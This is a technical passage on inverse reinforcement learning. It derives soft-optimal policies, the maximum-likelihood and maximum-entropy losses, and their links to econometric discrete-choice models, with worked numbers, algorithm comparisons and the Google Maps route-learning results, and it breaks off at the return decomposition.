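# Loss functions for learning rewards from demonstrations: how they relate and when they agree

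## The setting: demonstrations, rewards and soft-optimal behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with that function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the learner starts with a record of, say, somebody driving a car or flying a helicopter, and looks for a reward function under which those actions make sense. Most papers call the person or system whose behaviour was recorded the expert, but "demonstrator" is a safer word because the behaviour may be far from expert.

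Kalman posed a version of the problem for control systems in 1964 (*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2019), and Ng and Russell extended it to the decision processes of reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Econometricians have worked for decades on almost the same model, which they call dynamic discrete choice, to study decisions such as workers choosing between job offers or physicians choosing treatments. Kang proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) that the econometric model and the entropy-based one defined below coincide.

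People find rewards hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the curb, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state how much weight each of these should get, and showing someone how to drive is much easier than specifying those weights.

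Learning a reward has an advantage over copying the demonstrator's choices directly, because a reward may still apply after circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng rely on the whole field's presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is more brittle. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even a change in how noisily the environment responds can make a copied policy unusable. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward that applies across taxi routes, using GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers. Each destination creates a slightly different decision problem, so they assumed that the costs of turns and road types stay the same across destinations and learned a single set of cost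 weights from all the trips. A planner can use those weights to find a route to an address where no recorded trip ended.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity modelling, warns that a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than one city's congestion or sensor artefacts. Transfer is also limited mathematically. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations from one environment only partly determine the reward, and the undetermined part can matter in another environment.

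### The decision process

We use the finite-horizon setting of *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), restricted to finitely many states and actions. A decision process runs for $T$ steps, starting in a state $s_1$ drawn from a distribution $P_0$. At step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r_t(s_t,a_t)$, and the process moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P_t(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$.

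A trajectory is the whole sequence $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T)$. Policy and dynamics together fix its probability:

$$P^\pi(\tau)=P_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P_t(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

This is the trajectory distribution. The occupancy measure $\mu^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. Summing it over $t$ gives the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. The occupancy measure does not record which visits belonged to the same trajectory, but it is enough to compute the expected return (total reward), which equals $\sum_t\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi_t(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)$. In papers that use discounting, the reward is multiplied by a further factor $\gamma < 1$ at each later step.

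The running example is a process with two steps, two states $x$ and $y$, and two actions $a$ and $b$. It starts in $x$. At the first step, action $a$ always leads to $y$, while $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with probability 1/2 each, and both actions give zero reward. At the second step, $a$ gives a reward of $\theta_x$ in state $x$ and $\theta_y$ in state $y$, while $b$ gives zero in either state. The reward family, the set of reward functions the learner may choose from, is the set of pairs $\theta=(\theta_x,\theta_y)$.

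### Why the model needs noisy choice

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner must assume some link between the two. Assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally fails in two ways. First, as Ng and Russell identified, many rewards make the same policy optimal, and the reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal. Suppose the demonstrator in the running example always plays $a$ at both steps. Every $\theta$ with $\theta_y\ge 0$ and $\theta_y\ge\theta_x$ explains this perfectly, so $(0,2)$, $(-50,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(0,0)$ all fit equally well. Second, a single mistake can rule out too many rewards. If the demonstrator plays $b$ in state $y$ just once in a thousand trajectories, exact optimality requires both actions in $y$ to be optimal, which forces $\theta_y=0$ and $\theta_x\le 0$ and so eliminates every reward that gives reaching $y$ positive value. Ziebart and colleagues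 worried about this in practice, because their taxi data were noisy and the drivers imperfect. A model that expects occasional mistakes avoids both failures. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) stresses that such a model gives every finite log some positive probability. Under this model, the zero reward implies that the demonstrator picks actions uniformly at random, which is usually wrong.

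### Soft-optimal policies

The usual way to build in mistakes is to add a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective. The entropy of a distribution $q$ over actions is $H(q)=-\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$, with natural logarithms; it is zero for a certain choice and largest for a uniform one. The soft-optimal policy for a reward $r$ maximises

$$J(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,H\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

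where the entropy weight $\beta>0$ sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness. (Letters vary between papers. Kang, for one, writes $\beta$ for the discount factor and $\lambda$ for the entropy weight.)

Solving this takes one small lemma and then a recursion backwards in time. For the lemma, suppose there is a single choice to make and action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$. The agent picks $q$ to maximise $\sum_a q(a)Q(a)+\beta H(q)$, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a multiplier $\eta$ for that constraint, setting the derivative in $q(a)$ to zero gives

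$$Q(a)-\beta\log q(a)-\beta-\eta=0,$$

so $q(a)$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(a)/\beta)$. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Substituting it back gives the maximal value, $V=\beta\log\sum_a\exp(Q(a)/\beta)$, and normalising gives $q(a)=\exp((Q(a)-V)/\beta)$.

At the last step the agent faces exactly this problem with $Q_T(s,a)=r_T(s,a)$. One step earlier, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to. The agent can choose its later behaviour separately for each such state, so the lemma applies again, and so on back to the start. Setting $V_{T+1}=0$, the recursion is

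$$Q_t(s,a)=r_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s,a_t=a\big],$$

$$V_t(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q_t(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\exp\Big(\frac{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations, which are the ordinary Bellman equations with a smoothed maximum in place of the maximum over actions. The smoothed maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most $\beta$ times the logarithm of the number of actions, so as $\beta$ approaches zero the agent becomes an ordinary optimiser. The third line is the softmax policy.

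Kang derives the same equations without assuming that drivers enjoy randomness. In this version, the agent always takes the best action, but its reward for each action includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities exactly match those for entropy weight 1, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish the two models.

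### The example in numbers

Take $\beta=1$ and $\theta=(0,2)$. At the second step both actions in $x$ pay zero, so $V_2(x)=\log(1+1)=0.693$ and the agent flips a fair coin. In $y$, $V_2(y)=\log(e^2+1)=2.127$, and the agent plays $a$ with probability 0.881. At the first step, $Q_1(x,a)=2.127$ and $Q_1(x,b)=(0.693+2.127)/2=1.410$. The gap is 0.717, and the softmax turns it into a probability of 0.672 for action $a$. Multiplying along each branch gives the trajectory distribution:

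| Trajectory | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| x, a, then y, a | 0.592 | 2 |
| x, a, then y, b | 0.080 | 0 |
| x, b, then y, a | 0.144 | 2 |
| x, b, then y, b | 0.020 | 0 |
| x, b, then x, a | 0.082 | 0 |
| x, b, then x, b | 0.082 | 0 |

The expected reward is 1.47 and the expected entropy 1.05, which add up to $V_1(x)=2.52$. An agent that always played $a$ would earn a reward of 2 with no entropy, and so would score lower on $J$.

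The bonus covers only the randomness of the agent's own choices. If it covered the randomness of the whole trajectory, the coin flip behind action $b$ would earn an extra $\log 2$, and the probability of $a$ would fall to 0.506 with no change in the reward. Gleave and Toyer give this preference for uncertain outcomes as the reason to use the narrower entropy whenever transitions are random. The definition also applies the softmax to soft values. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, list an alternative model, common in Bayesian work, that applies it to the ordinary optimal values. Those are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ here, so the probability of $a$ is 0.731. A learner who assumes the wrong one of these models will therefore infer the wrong reward even with unlimited data.

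The example also shows that a reward can remain useful when the effects of actions change. Suppose the two actions at the first step swap effects, so that $b$ leads to $y$ for certain and $a$ flips the coin. An agent that plans afresh with $\theta=(0,2)$ switches to playing $b$ with probability 0.672 and still has an expected reward of 1.47, whereas an agent that copied the old policy keeps playing $a$ with probability 0.672 and has an expected reward of 1.17. This comparison assumes that the learner found the right $\theta$, which demonstrations may not determine, because even under soft optimality different rewards can produce identical behaviour.

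### Measuring the fit

Scoring a candidate reward requires some way to compare its behaviour with the demonstrator's. The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\log\frac{P}{Q}\Big].$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. With the demonstrator as $P$ and the learner as $Q$, it is the forward KL, which averages over what the demonstrator does. Swapping them gives the reverse KL, which averages over what the learner does. Suppose the demonstrator plays $a$ with probability 0.672 at the first step and the learner always plays $a$. The forward KL is infinite because the demonstrator sometimes plays an action that the learner never plays. The reverse KL is only $\log(1/0.672)=0.398$ because the demonstrator also plays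 $a$ fairly often.

For whole trajectories the forward KL takes a convenient form. The starting and transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\pi^E}\,\|\,P^{\pi}\big)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^E_t(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big],$$

with $\pi^E$ for the demonstrator's policy. The numerator does not depend on the learner. Minimising the forward KL therefore means maximising the expected log-probability that the learner's policy gives to the demonstrator's actions.

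The learner cannot compute that expectation, since it has only $n$ recorded trajectories. Given any loss $\ell$ that scores a candidate on one trajectory, the population loss averages $\ell$ over the demonstrator's true trajectory distribution, and the empirical loss averages it over the sample. The learner minimises the empirical loss, with the aim of achieving a low population loss. In ten trajectories from the running example, the demonstrator might play $a$ seven times at the first step, which gives a frequency of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.672. The environment's random transitions add further sampling error. Each play of $b$ leads to $x$ with probability 0.5, so the observed frequency of $x$ after three plays of $b$ cannot equal its true probability.

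Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning, without using a reward or the environment. Its standard loss is the empirical average of $-\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)$, which is, up to a constant, the sample version of the forward KL just derived. If the policy is an unrestricted table, cloning returns the observed frequencies, 0.7 in the sample above, but the log doesn't determine the table's entries for states it doesn't contain. Abbeel and Ng ran a baseline of this form on a 128 by 128 grid. It repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell where it had seen one and moved at random everywhere else.

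Reward-learning methods evaluate a candidate reward by one of four criteria. Under the likelihood criterion, the best reward is the one whose soft-optimal policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Under a divergence criterion, it is the one whose soft-optimal policy produces a distribution over trajectories or state-action pairs closest to the demonstrator's, under a measure such as KL. Under the return-gap criterion, it is the one with the smallest gap between the best achievable return and the demonstrations' return. Under the margin criterion, it is the reward of bounded size for which the demonstrations' return exceeds the alternative policies' returns by the most.

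## Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

A learner that uses the likelihood criterion works in a loop. It proposes parameters $\theta$ for the reward $r^\theta$, solves the soft Bellman equations, scores the recorded actions by the log-probability that the resulting policy $\pi^\theta$ gives them, and changes $\theta$ to raise the score. With unlimited data, the loop minimises the population likelihood loss

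$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi^\theta_t(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The update to $\theta$ reduces to a difference between two averages, even though changing the reward in one state changes the value of every earlier state from which the agent can reach it, and so changes the policy in those states too.

### The gradient

The derivative of a smoothed maximum is an average weighted by the softmax probabilities. Differentiating the soft Bellman equations in $\theta$ therefore gives

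$$\nabla V_t(s)=\sum_a\pi^\theta_t(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q_t(s,a),$$

$$\nabla Q_t(s,a)=\nabla r^\theta_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s,a\big].$$

Substituting one line into the other at each step, from the first to the last, shows that the average of $\nabla V_1(s_1)$ is the expected sum of reward gradients under the learner's own policy, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\theta}[\sum_t\nabla r^\theta_t]$.

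The log-probability of an action is $(Q_t-V_t)/\beta$, so

$$\beta\,\nabla\log\pi^\theta_t(a_t\mid s_t)=\nabla r^\theta_t(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]-\nabla V_t(s_t).$$

Now sum over $t$ and average over the demonstrator's trajectories. The demonstrator faces the same dynamics as the learner, so the middle term at each step cancels the last term at the following step. Only the reward gradients and $-\nabla V_1(s_1)$ survive:

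$$-\nabla L(\theta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla r^\theta_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\theta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla r^\theta_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) prove the discounted version, which multiplies step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. The derivation doesn't require the demonstrator to be soft-optimal, but it does require averaging over the true transitions. In a finite log with random transitions, the cancellation is only approximate, so the likelihood loss and the min-max loss differ.

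In the running example with $\beta=1$, the demonstrator is soft-optimal for $\theta=(0,2)$ and the learner starts at $(0,0)$, where it chooses actions at random. The derivative of the reward in $\theta_y$ is 1 when the agent plays $a$ in state $y$ at the second step, and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator does this with probability 0.736 and the learner with probability 0.375, so the update raises $\theta_y$ by 0.361 times the step size. For $\theta_x$ the two probabilities are 0.082 and 0.125, so the update lowers $\theta_x$ slightly. One step of size 1 cuts the loss from 1.386 to 1.268. The minimum, 1.052, is at $(0,2)$, where the two averages agree. It is the only minimum because the learner already knows that the reward for $b$ is zero. Economists call such an action an anchor action.

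### Maximum entropy leads to the same estimate

If the reward is linear, $r^\theta_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi_t(s,a)$ with known features $\phi$, then its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is the feature vector $\phi_t(s,a)$. The gradient of the loss is then zero exactly when the learner's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, $\mu^E=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}[\sum_t\phi_t]$.

One can also start from that matching condition. Many policies usually satisfy it. Jaynes's maximum entropy principle of 1957 recommends the one that commits to the least beyond the known averages, which here means solving

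$$\max_\pi\;H_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t\phi_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mu^E.$$

The quantity $H_c$ is the causal entropy. With one multiplier per feature, collected in a vector $\theta$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t\theta\cdot\phi_t(s_t,a_t)+H\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]-\theta\cdot\mu^E.$$

For fixed $\theta$, the expectation is the objective $J$ of an agent with reward $\theta\cdot\phi$ and entropy weight 1. Its maximiser is therefore the soft-optimal policy $\pi^\theta$, and the multipliers turn out to be reward weights. Substituting the maximiser gives the dual function

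$$D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[V^\theta_1(s_1)\big]-\theta\cdot\mu^E,$$

and the dual problem is to minimise $D$. Its gradient is the learner's feature expectations minus the demonstrator's, the same as the gradient of $L$ for $\beta=1$, so $D$ and $L$ can differ only by a constant. At $\theta=0$ the policy is uniform and both equal $T$ times the logarithm of the number of actions, so the constant is zero. Minimising the likelihood loss is the dual of maximising causal entropy.

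The two problems also have the same optimal value. For any policy that matches the features, the Lagrangian equals the policy's entropy, so that entropy is at most $D(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. At a minimiser $\theta^*$ the gradient is zero, so $\pi^{\theta^*}$ matches the features and its entropy equals $D(\theta^*)$, which is the most any matching policy can have. In the running example, the smallest loss and the largest entropy are both 1.052. Zeng and colleagues prove that the optimal values are equal for discounted problems with an infinite horizon, and credit the finite-horizon result to Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013).

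The dual function $D$ is a maximum of functions that are linear in $\theta$, so it is convex, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This guarantee does not hold for a neural-network reward. $D$ may also have no minimiser. If the demonstrator always plays $a$, no finite $\theta_y$ gives that action probability 1, and the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta_y$ grows.

Maximum likelihood over a linear family therefore depends on the demonstrator only through $\mu^E$. Consider a demonstrator who plays $a$ half the time at the first step, then plays $a$ with probability 0.328 in $x$ and 0.982 in $y$. This demonstrator has the same feature expectations as before, so maximum likelihood again returns $\theta=(0,2)$ and predicts $a$ with probability 0.672 at the first step, when the correct probability is 0.5. No amount of data will correct this error within the linear family.

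### Random transitions

Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper on taxi routes used the entropy of the whole trajectory distribution. On a road network, where a turn always leads to the same street, trajectory entropy equals causal entropy, so this does no harm. When transitions are random, trajectory entropy also counts the environment's randomness, which creates the preference for the coin flip seen earlier. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a risk-seeking bias.

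For random transitions, the 2008 paper used an approximate formula that makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}$ times the product of its transition probabilities. This formula has a different fault, which is that it gives extra weight to trajectories with lucky outcomes, as if the agent could choose those outcomes. In the running example with $\theta=(0,2)$, it gives action $a$ a probability of 0.618 at the first step. After $b$, it puts the agent in $y$ with probability 0.81, but the coin is fair, so no policy can produce that distribution.

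Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected the model in 2010 by maximising causal entropy while holding the transition probabilities fixed. The maximisation is then over policies, the only thing the agent controls, and it yields the soft Bellman equations.

Snoswell and co-authors took another route in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They replaced entropy maximisation with the minimisation of a KL divergence from a reference distribution $P_0$ over trajectories, still subject to matching features. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

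$$P(\tau)=\frac{P_0(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of the features along the trajectory and $Z(\theta)$ normalises. If $P_0$ comes from choosing actions uniformly in the real environment, this is the 2008 formula, now with an exact derivation. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, a reference that is uniform over trajectories turns KL minimisation back into entropy maximisation. The new derivation also brings in relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method with a KL objective. But it justifies the formula only as a statistical model of trajectories. The minimisation still ranges over distributions that the environment cannot produce, so the 0.81 in the example stays, and causal entropy remains the better model of an agent that cannot choose its luck.

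The paper also found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximated the required visit frequencies, and that computing them exactly improved the learned rewards.

This KL divergence compares the learner with a reference, whereas the likelihood loss corresponds to the forward KL from the demonstrator's trajectories to the learner's. *f-IRL* (2020) classifies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, its neural-network version, and guided cost learning, a sampling-based method for robots, as forward-KL methods.

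### The economists' version

The economists' dynamic discrete choice model, with its private Gumbel shocks, leads to the same likelihood, and the proof is short. Write $\varepsilon(a)$ for the shock to action $a$, so that the agent picks the action with the largest $Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)$. If the shocks are independent across actions and over time, with mean zero and unit scale, then $\varepsilon(a)\le z$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(z+c)})$, where $c\approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The probability that every action is worth at most $z$ is

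$$\prod_a\exp\big(-e^{-(z+c-Q(a))}\big)=\exp\big(-e^{-(z+c-V)}\big),\qquad V=\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}.$$

So the value of the best action has a Gumbel distribution too, with mean $V$, which is the smoothed maximum in the soft Bellman equations. The probability of choosing $a$ comes from integrating the density of its value at $z$ times the probability that every other action is worth less:

$$\int e^{-(z+c-Q(a))}\exp\big(-e^{-(z+c-V)}\big)\,dz=e^{Q(a)-V}.$$

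This is the softmax with $\beta=1$, and shocks with scale $\beta$ give the general case. The economists' likelihood of a log is a product of softmax probabilities and transition probabilities. If $\theta$ affects only the reward, the transition terms are constants and the estimate is the one derived above. The transition terms matter when the analyst also wants to estimate the agent's beliefs about transitions.

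In this model, the entropy term is the average shock of the chosen action. Given that the agent chose $a$, the mean shock for $a$ is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is larger for less likely actions because the agent takes an unattractive action only when that action's shock is large. Averaging over actions gives the entropy. Rawat and Rust prefer this interpretation because they see no clear reason for people to care about the entropy of their own policy. They also say that the assumptions are restrictive and that economists chose them largely for ease of computation. Normally distributed shocks have no such formulas, and shocks that persist over time make estimation much more computationally demanding.

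### Computing the estimate

The loop at the start of this section is essentially the nested fixed point algorithm, which Rust developed in the late 1980s. An outer search adjusts $\theta$, and an inner routine solves the soft Bellman equations to convergence for every $\theta$ it tries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that for linear rewards this algorithm has the same policy and gradient as maximum causal entropy. Most of the computation goes into the inner routine. In discounted problems, simple iteration shrinks the error by only a factor of $\gamma$ per pass, which is slow when $\gamma$ is near 1. Newton's method needs few passes, but the number of operations per pass grows with the cube of the number of states.

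Hotz and Miller's 1993 method avoids repeated solving by estimating the demonstrator's future choice probabilities from recorded frequencies. It computes the value of following those probabilities, then applies the softmax to that value. For a linear reward this value is linear in $\theta$, so the learner can compute its coefficients once and reuse them at every update. In the running example, the exact value of being in $y$ is $\log(1+e^{\theta_y})$. Hotz and Miller's version is $p\,\theta_y+H(p)$, where $p$ is the recorded frequency of $a$ in $y$ and $H(p)$ is the entropy of that choice. If $\theta_y=2$ and $p$ is 0.8 instead of the true 0.881, the approximate value is 2.100 and the exact value is 2.127. The error is small because the true frequency maximises $p\,\theta_y+H(p)$, and near a maximum small errors in $p$ barely change the value.

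Aguirregabiria and Mira built on this property in 2002 with nested pseudo-likelihood. After fitting $\theta$ with the recorded frequencies, the learner computes the policy that $\theta$ implies, replaces the frequencies with that policy, and fits again. If the process converges, it gives the nested fixed point estimate, usually in fewer than ten rounds. Whether it converges depends on the recorded frequencies being close enough to the true choice probabilities.

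Sanghvi and colleagues measured the savings on test problems that included MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, and Objectworld, a grid where rewards depend on nearby coloured objects.

| Problem | Nested fixed point | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Hotz–Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 10,000 states | 4,196 s | 589 s | 194 s |
| Objectworld, 32 by 32 grid, 4 colours | 472 s | 30 s | 11 s |
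| Objectworld, 64 by 64 grid, 4 colours | 10,699 s | 341 s | 104 s |

With plenty of demonstrations, all three methods recovered similar rewards. With few, their performance depended on the features. In a grid with only three features (path, obstacle and goal), a handful of trajectories was enough to estimate the feature expectations, and the full solution did well. The two approximations did badly because they also need to estimate how often the demonstrator chooses each action, including in states it rarely visited. In MountainCar, where each state had its own feature, all three methods did poorly until they had about 400 trajectories. The approximations are faster, so they are a good default unless there are few demonstrations and a few informative features.

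All of these methods need the transition probabilities, either known or estimated. Kang stresses that in high-dimensional problems, errors in the estimated transitions carry through to the reward. Rawat and Rust cite newer estimators by Oğuz and Bray (2026) that remove the inner loop by using a dual form of the Bellman equation. These estimators are reportedly up to three orders of magnitude faster and support neural-network rewards.

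Zeng and colleagues keep the exact likelihood objective but do not fully solve the inner problem before updating the reward. Each iteration of their algorithm improves the current policy once, samples one trajectory from the demonstrator and one from that policy, and moves $\theta$ in the direction of the difference between their reward gradients. The policy therefore always lags behind the one that $\theta$ implies. The proof limits this lag by making the reward steps small, in proportion to $K^{-1/2}$ for a run of $K$ iterations. Both the average error in the log-policy and the average squared size of the gradient then shrink at the rate $K^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. The algorithm converges to the global optimum for linear rewards, but only to a point where the gradient vanishes for a neural network. The theorem also assumes that the learner can evaluate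 its current policy exactly, whereas the practical version uses a few steps of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

They tested the practical version on five simulated robots, with a single demonstrated trajectory for each. It has two variants, one with rewards on states and one with rewards on state-action pairs, and the better of them scored highest among the learning methods on all five robots. Some margins were small. On the Walker robot, it scored 4,505, compared with 4,464 for f-IRL and 5,344 for the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning failed with so little data, scoring −14 on the same robot. Unlike cloning, the algorithm has to run its policy in the environment during training.

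### From grid worlds to Google Maps

Early comparisons on small problems favoured likelihood. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with policy matching, which minimises squared differences between policies, and with MWAL, which matches feature expectations. On two grid worlds, all three came close to the demonstrator's return. The third problem was to sail a boat to a goal in shifting wind, with a penalty of 100,000 for moving straight into the wind and a few points for other moves. With 5,120 demonstrated trajectories, likelihood equalled the demonstrator's return of −11.76, while policy matching averaged −1,630 and MWAL −15,440. The policies differed much less than the returns did. The likelihood policy matched the demonstrator's action in 94% of states and the policy-matching one in 91%, and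 most of the lost return came from a few moves into the wind. Ratia and colleagues computed the likelihood by applying the softmax to ordinary optimal values, as Bayesian methods do, so their result is not direct evidence about the soft-optimal model.

The largest published application is the route model in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023). The road network has about 200 million states, the training data cover 110 million trips, and the largest reward model has 360 million parameters, mostly one adjustment per road segment. The paper's headline result is a 16–24% improvement in route quality at a global scale. Route quality is the share of suggested routes that exactly match the one the traveller took, and the baseline uses travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The 24% figure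 is for mopeds and other two-wheelers and comes only from test cities, because the team had no worldwide data for them.

The team used a different likelihood from the one derived above. They assumed that a traveller chooses softly for the first $H$ steps, weighing all possible routes, and then follows the single best path to the destination. An infinite $H$ gives the maximum entropy model, $H=1$ gives the softmax over ordinary optimal values, and $H=0$ gives a margin method. In the test cities, $H=10$ was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. A finite $H$ also avoids a failure specific to routing without a time limit. If the road costs are too close to zero, the number of looping routes grows with length faster than their weights shrink, so the sum over routes diverges and the maximum entropy loss becomes infinite.

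The choice among these likelihoods made little difference. With the richest reward model, exact-match rates for driving in the nine test cities were 50.3% for the mixed model, 50.1% for maximum entropy, 49.9% for the softmax over optimal values and 46.8% for the margin method. Changing the reward model mattered more, since maximum entropy with a simple linear reward reached only 45.2%. Some of that gain came from parameters that corrected errors in the map rather than describing anyone's preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the fitted model gave that segment a large positive reward.

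The same experiments show that a reward with a better likelihood can match fewer routes. Under maximum entropy, a neural-network reward had a loss of 3.7 per trip and matched 45.4% of routes, while a linear reward with separate road-segment parameters had a loss of 26.7 and matched 49.2%. One reason this can happen is that Google Maps serves only the highest-reward route. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves that route unchanged but changes the probability of every alternative, which can make the likelihood much worse.

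## The min-max loss and when it agrees with likelihood

The dual function $D(\theta)$ in the maximum entropy derivation was the best entropy-regularised return available under a reward, minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward. This difference makes sense for nonlinear rewards too, and many algorithms minimise it directly without computing a likelihood. Write $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ for the average over a log of $n$ trajectories. The min-max loss of a reward $r$ is

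$$\hat L^{\mathrm{MM}}(r)=J^*(r)-\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_t r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J^*(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi).$$

Here $J^*(r)=\mathbb{E}[V_1(s_1)]$, and $L^{\mathrm{MM}}$ without the hat is the population version.

### The game behind the loss

Writing out the maximum turns the fitting problem into a game between two players:

$$\min_r\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t(s_t,a_t)+\beta H\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_t r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

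The policy player looks for behaviour that scores higher than the demonstrations under the current reward. The reward player picks a reward from the allowed family to keep this advantage small. If the reward places a high value on something the demonstrator rarely does, the policy player can do it more often and gain a large advantage, so the reward player does better by lowering that value. With linear rewards, the game reaches equilibrium when the policy's feature expectations match those of the demonstrations, as in the maximum entropy problem.

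Without the entropy term, the reward player could choose the zero reward, under which every policy earns the same and the loss is zero. The entropy term raises the loss for that choice, because the policy player can then gain the full entropy of acting at random. Methods that train a discriminator to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's are based on a variant of this game.

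### The return decomposition

The softmax policy connects this loss to the likelihood. For any recorded step,

$$-\beta\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)=V_t(s_t)-r_t(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

Now add and subtract $V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$, the value of the state that the process actually reached. The right-hand side becomes

$$V_t(s_t)-V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-r_t(s_t,a_t)+\delta_t,\qquad \delta_t=V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

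Summing over $t$ cancels all the values except $V_1(s_1)$, because $V_{T+1}=0$. The starting state may also be random, so write $V_1(s_1)=J^*(r)+\delta_0$, where $\delta_0$ is the value of the actual starting state minus the average over possible starting states. This gives the identity that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the return decomposition:

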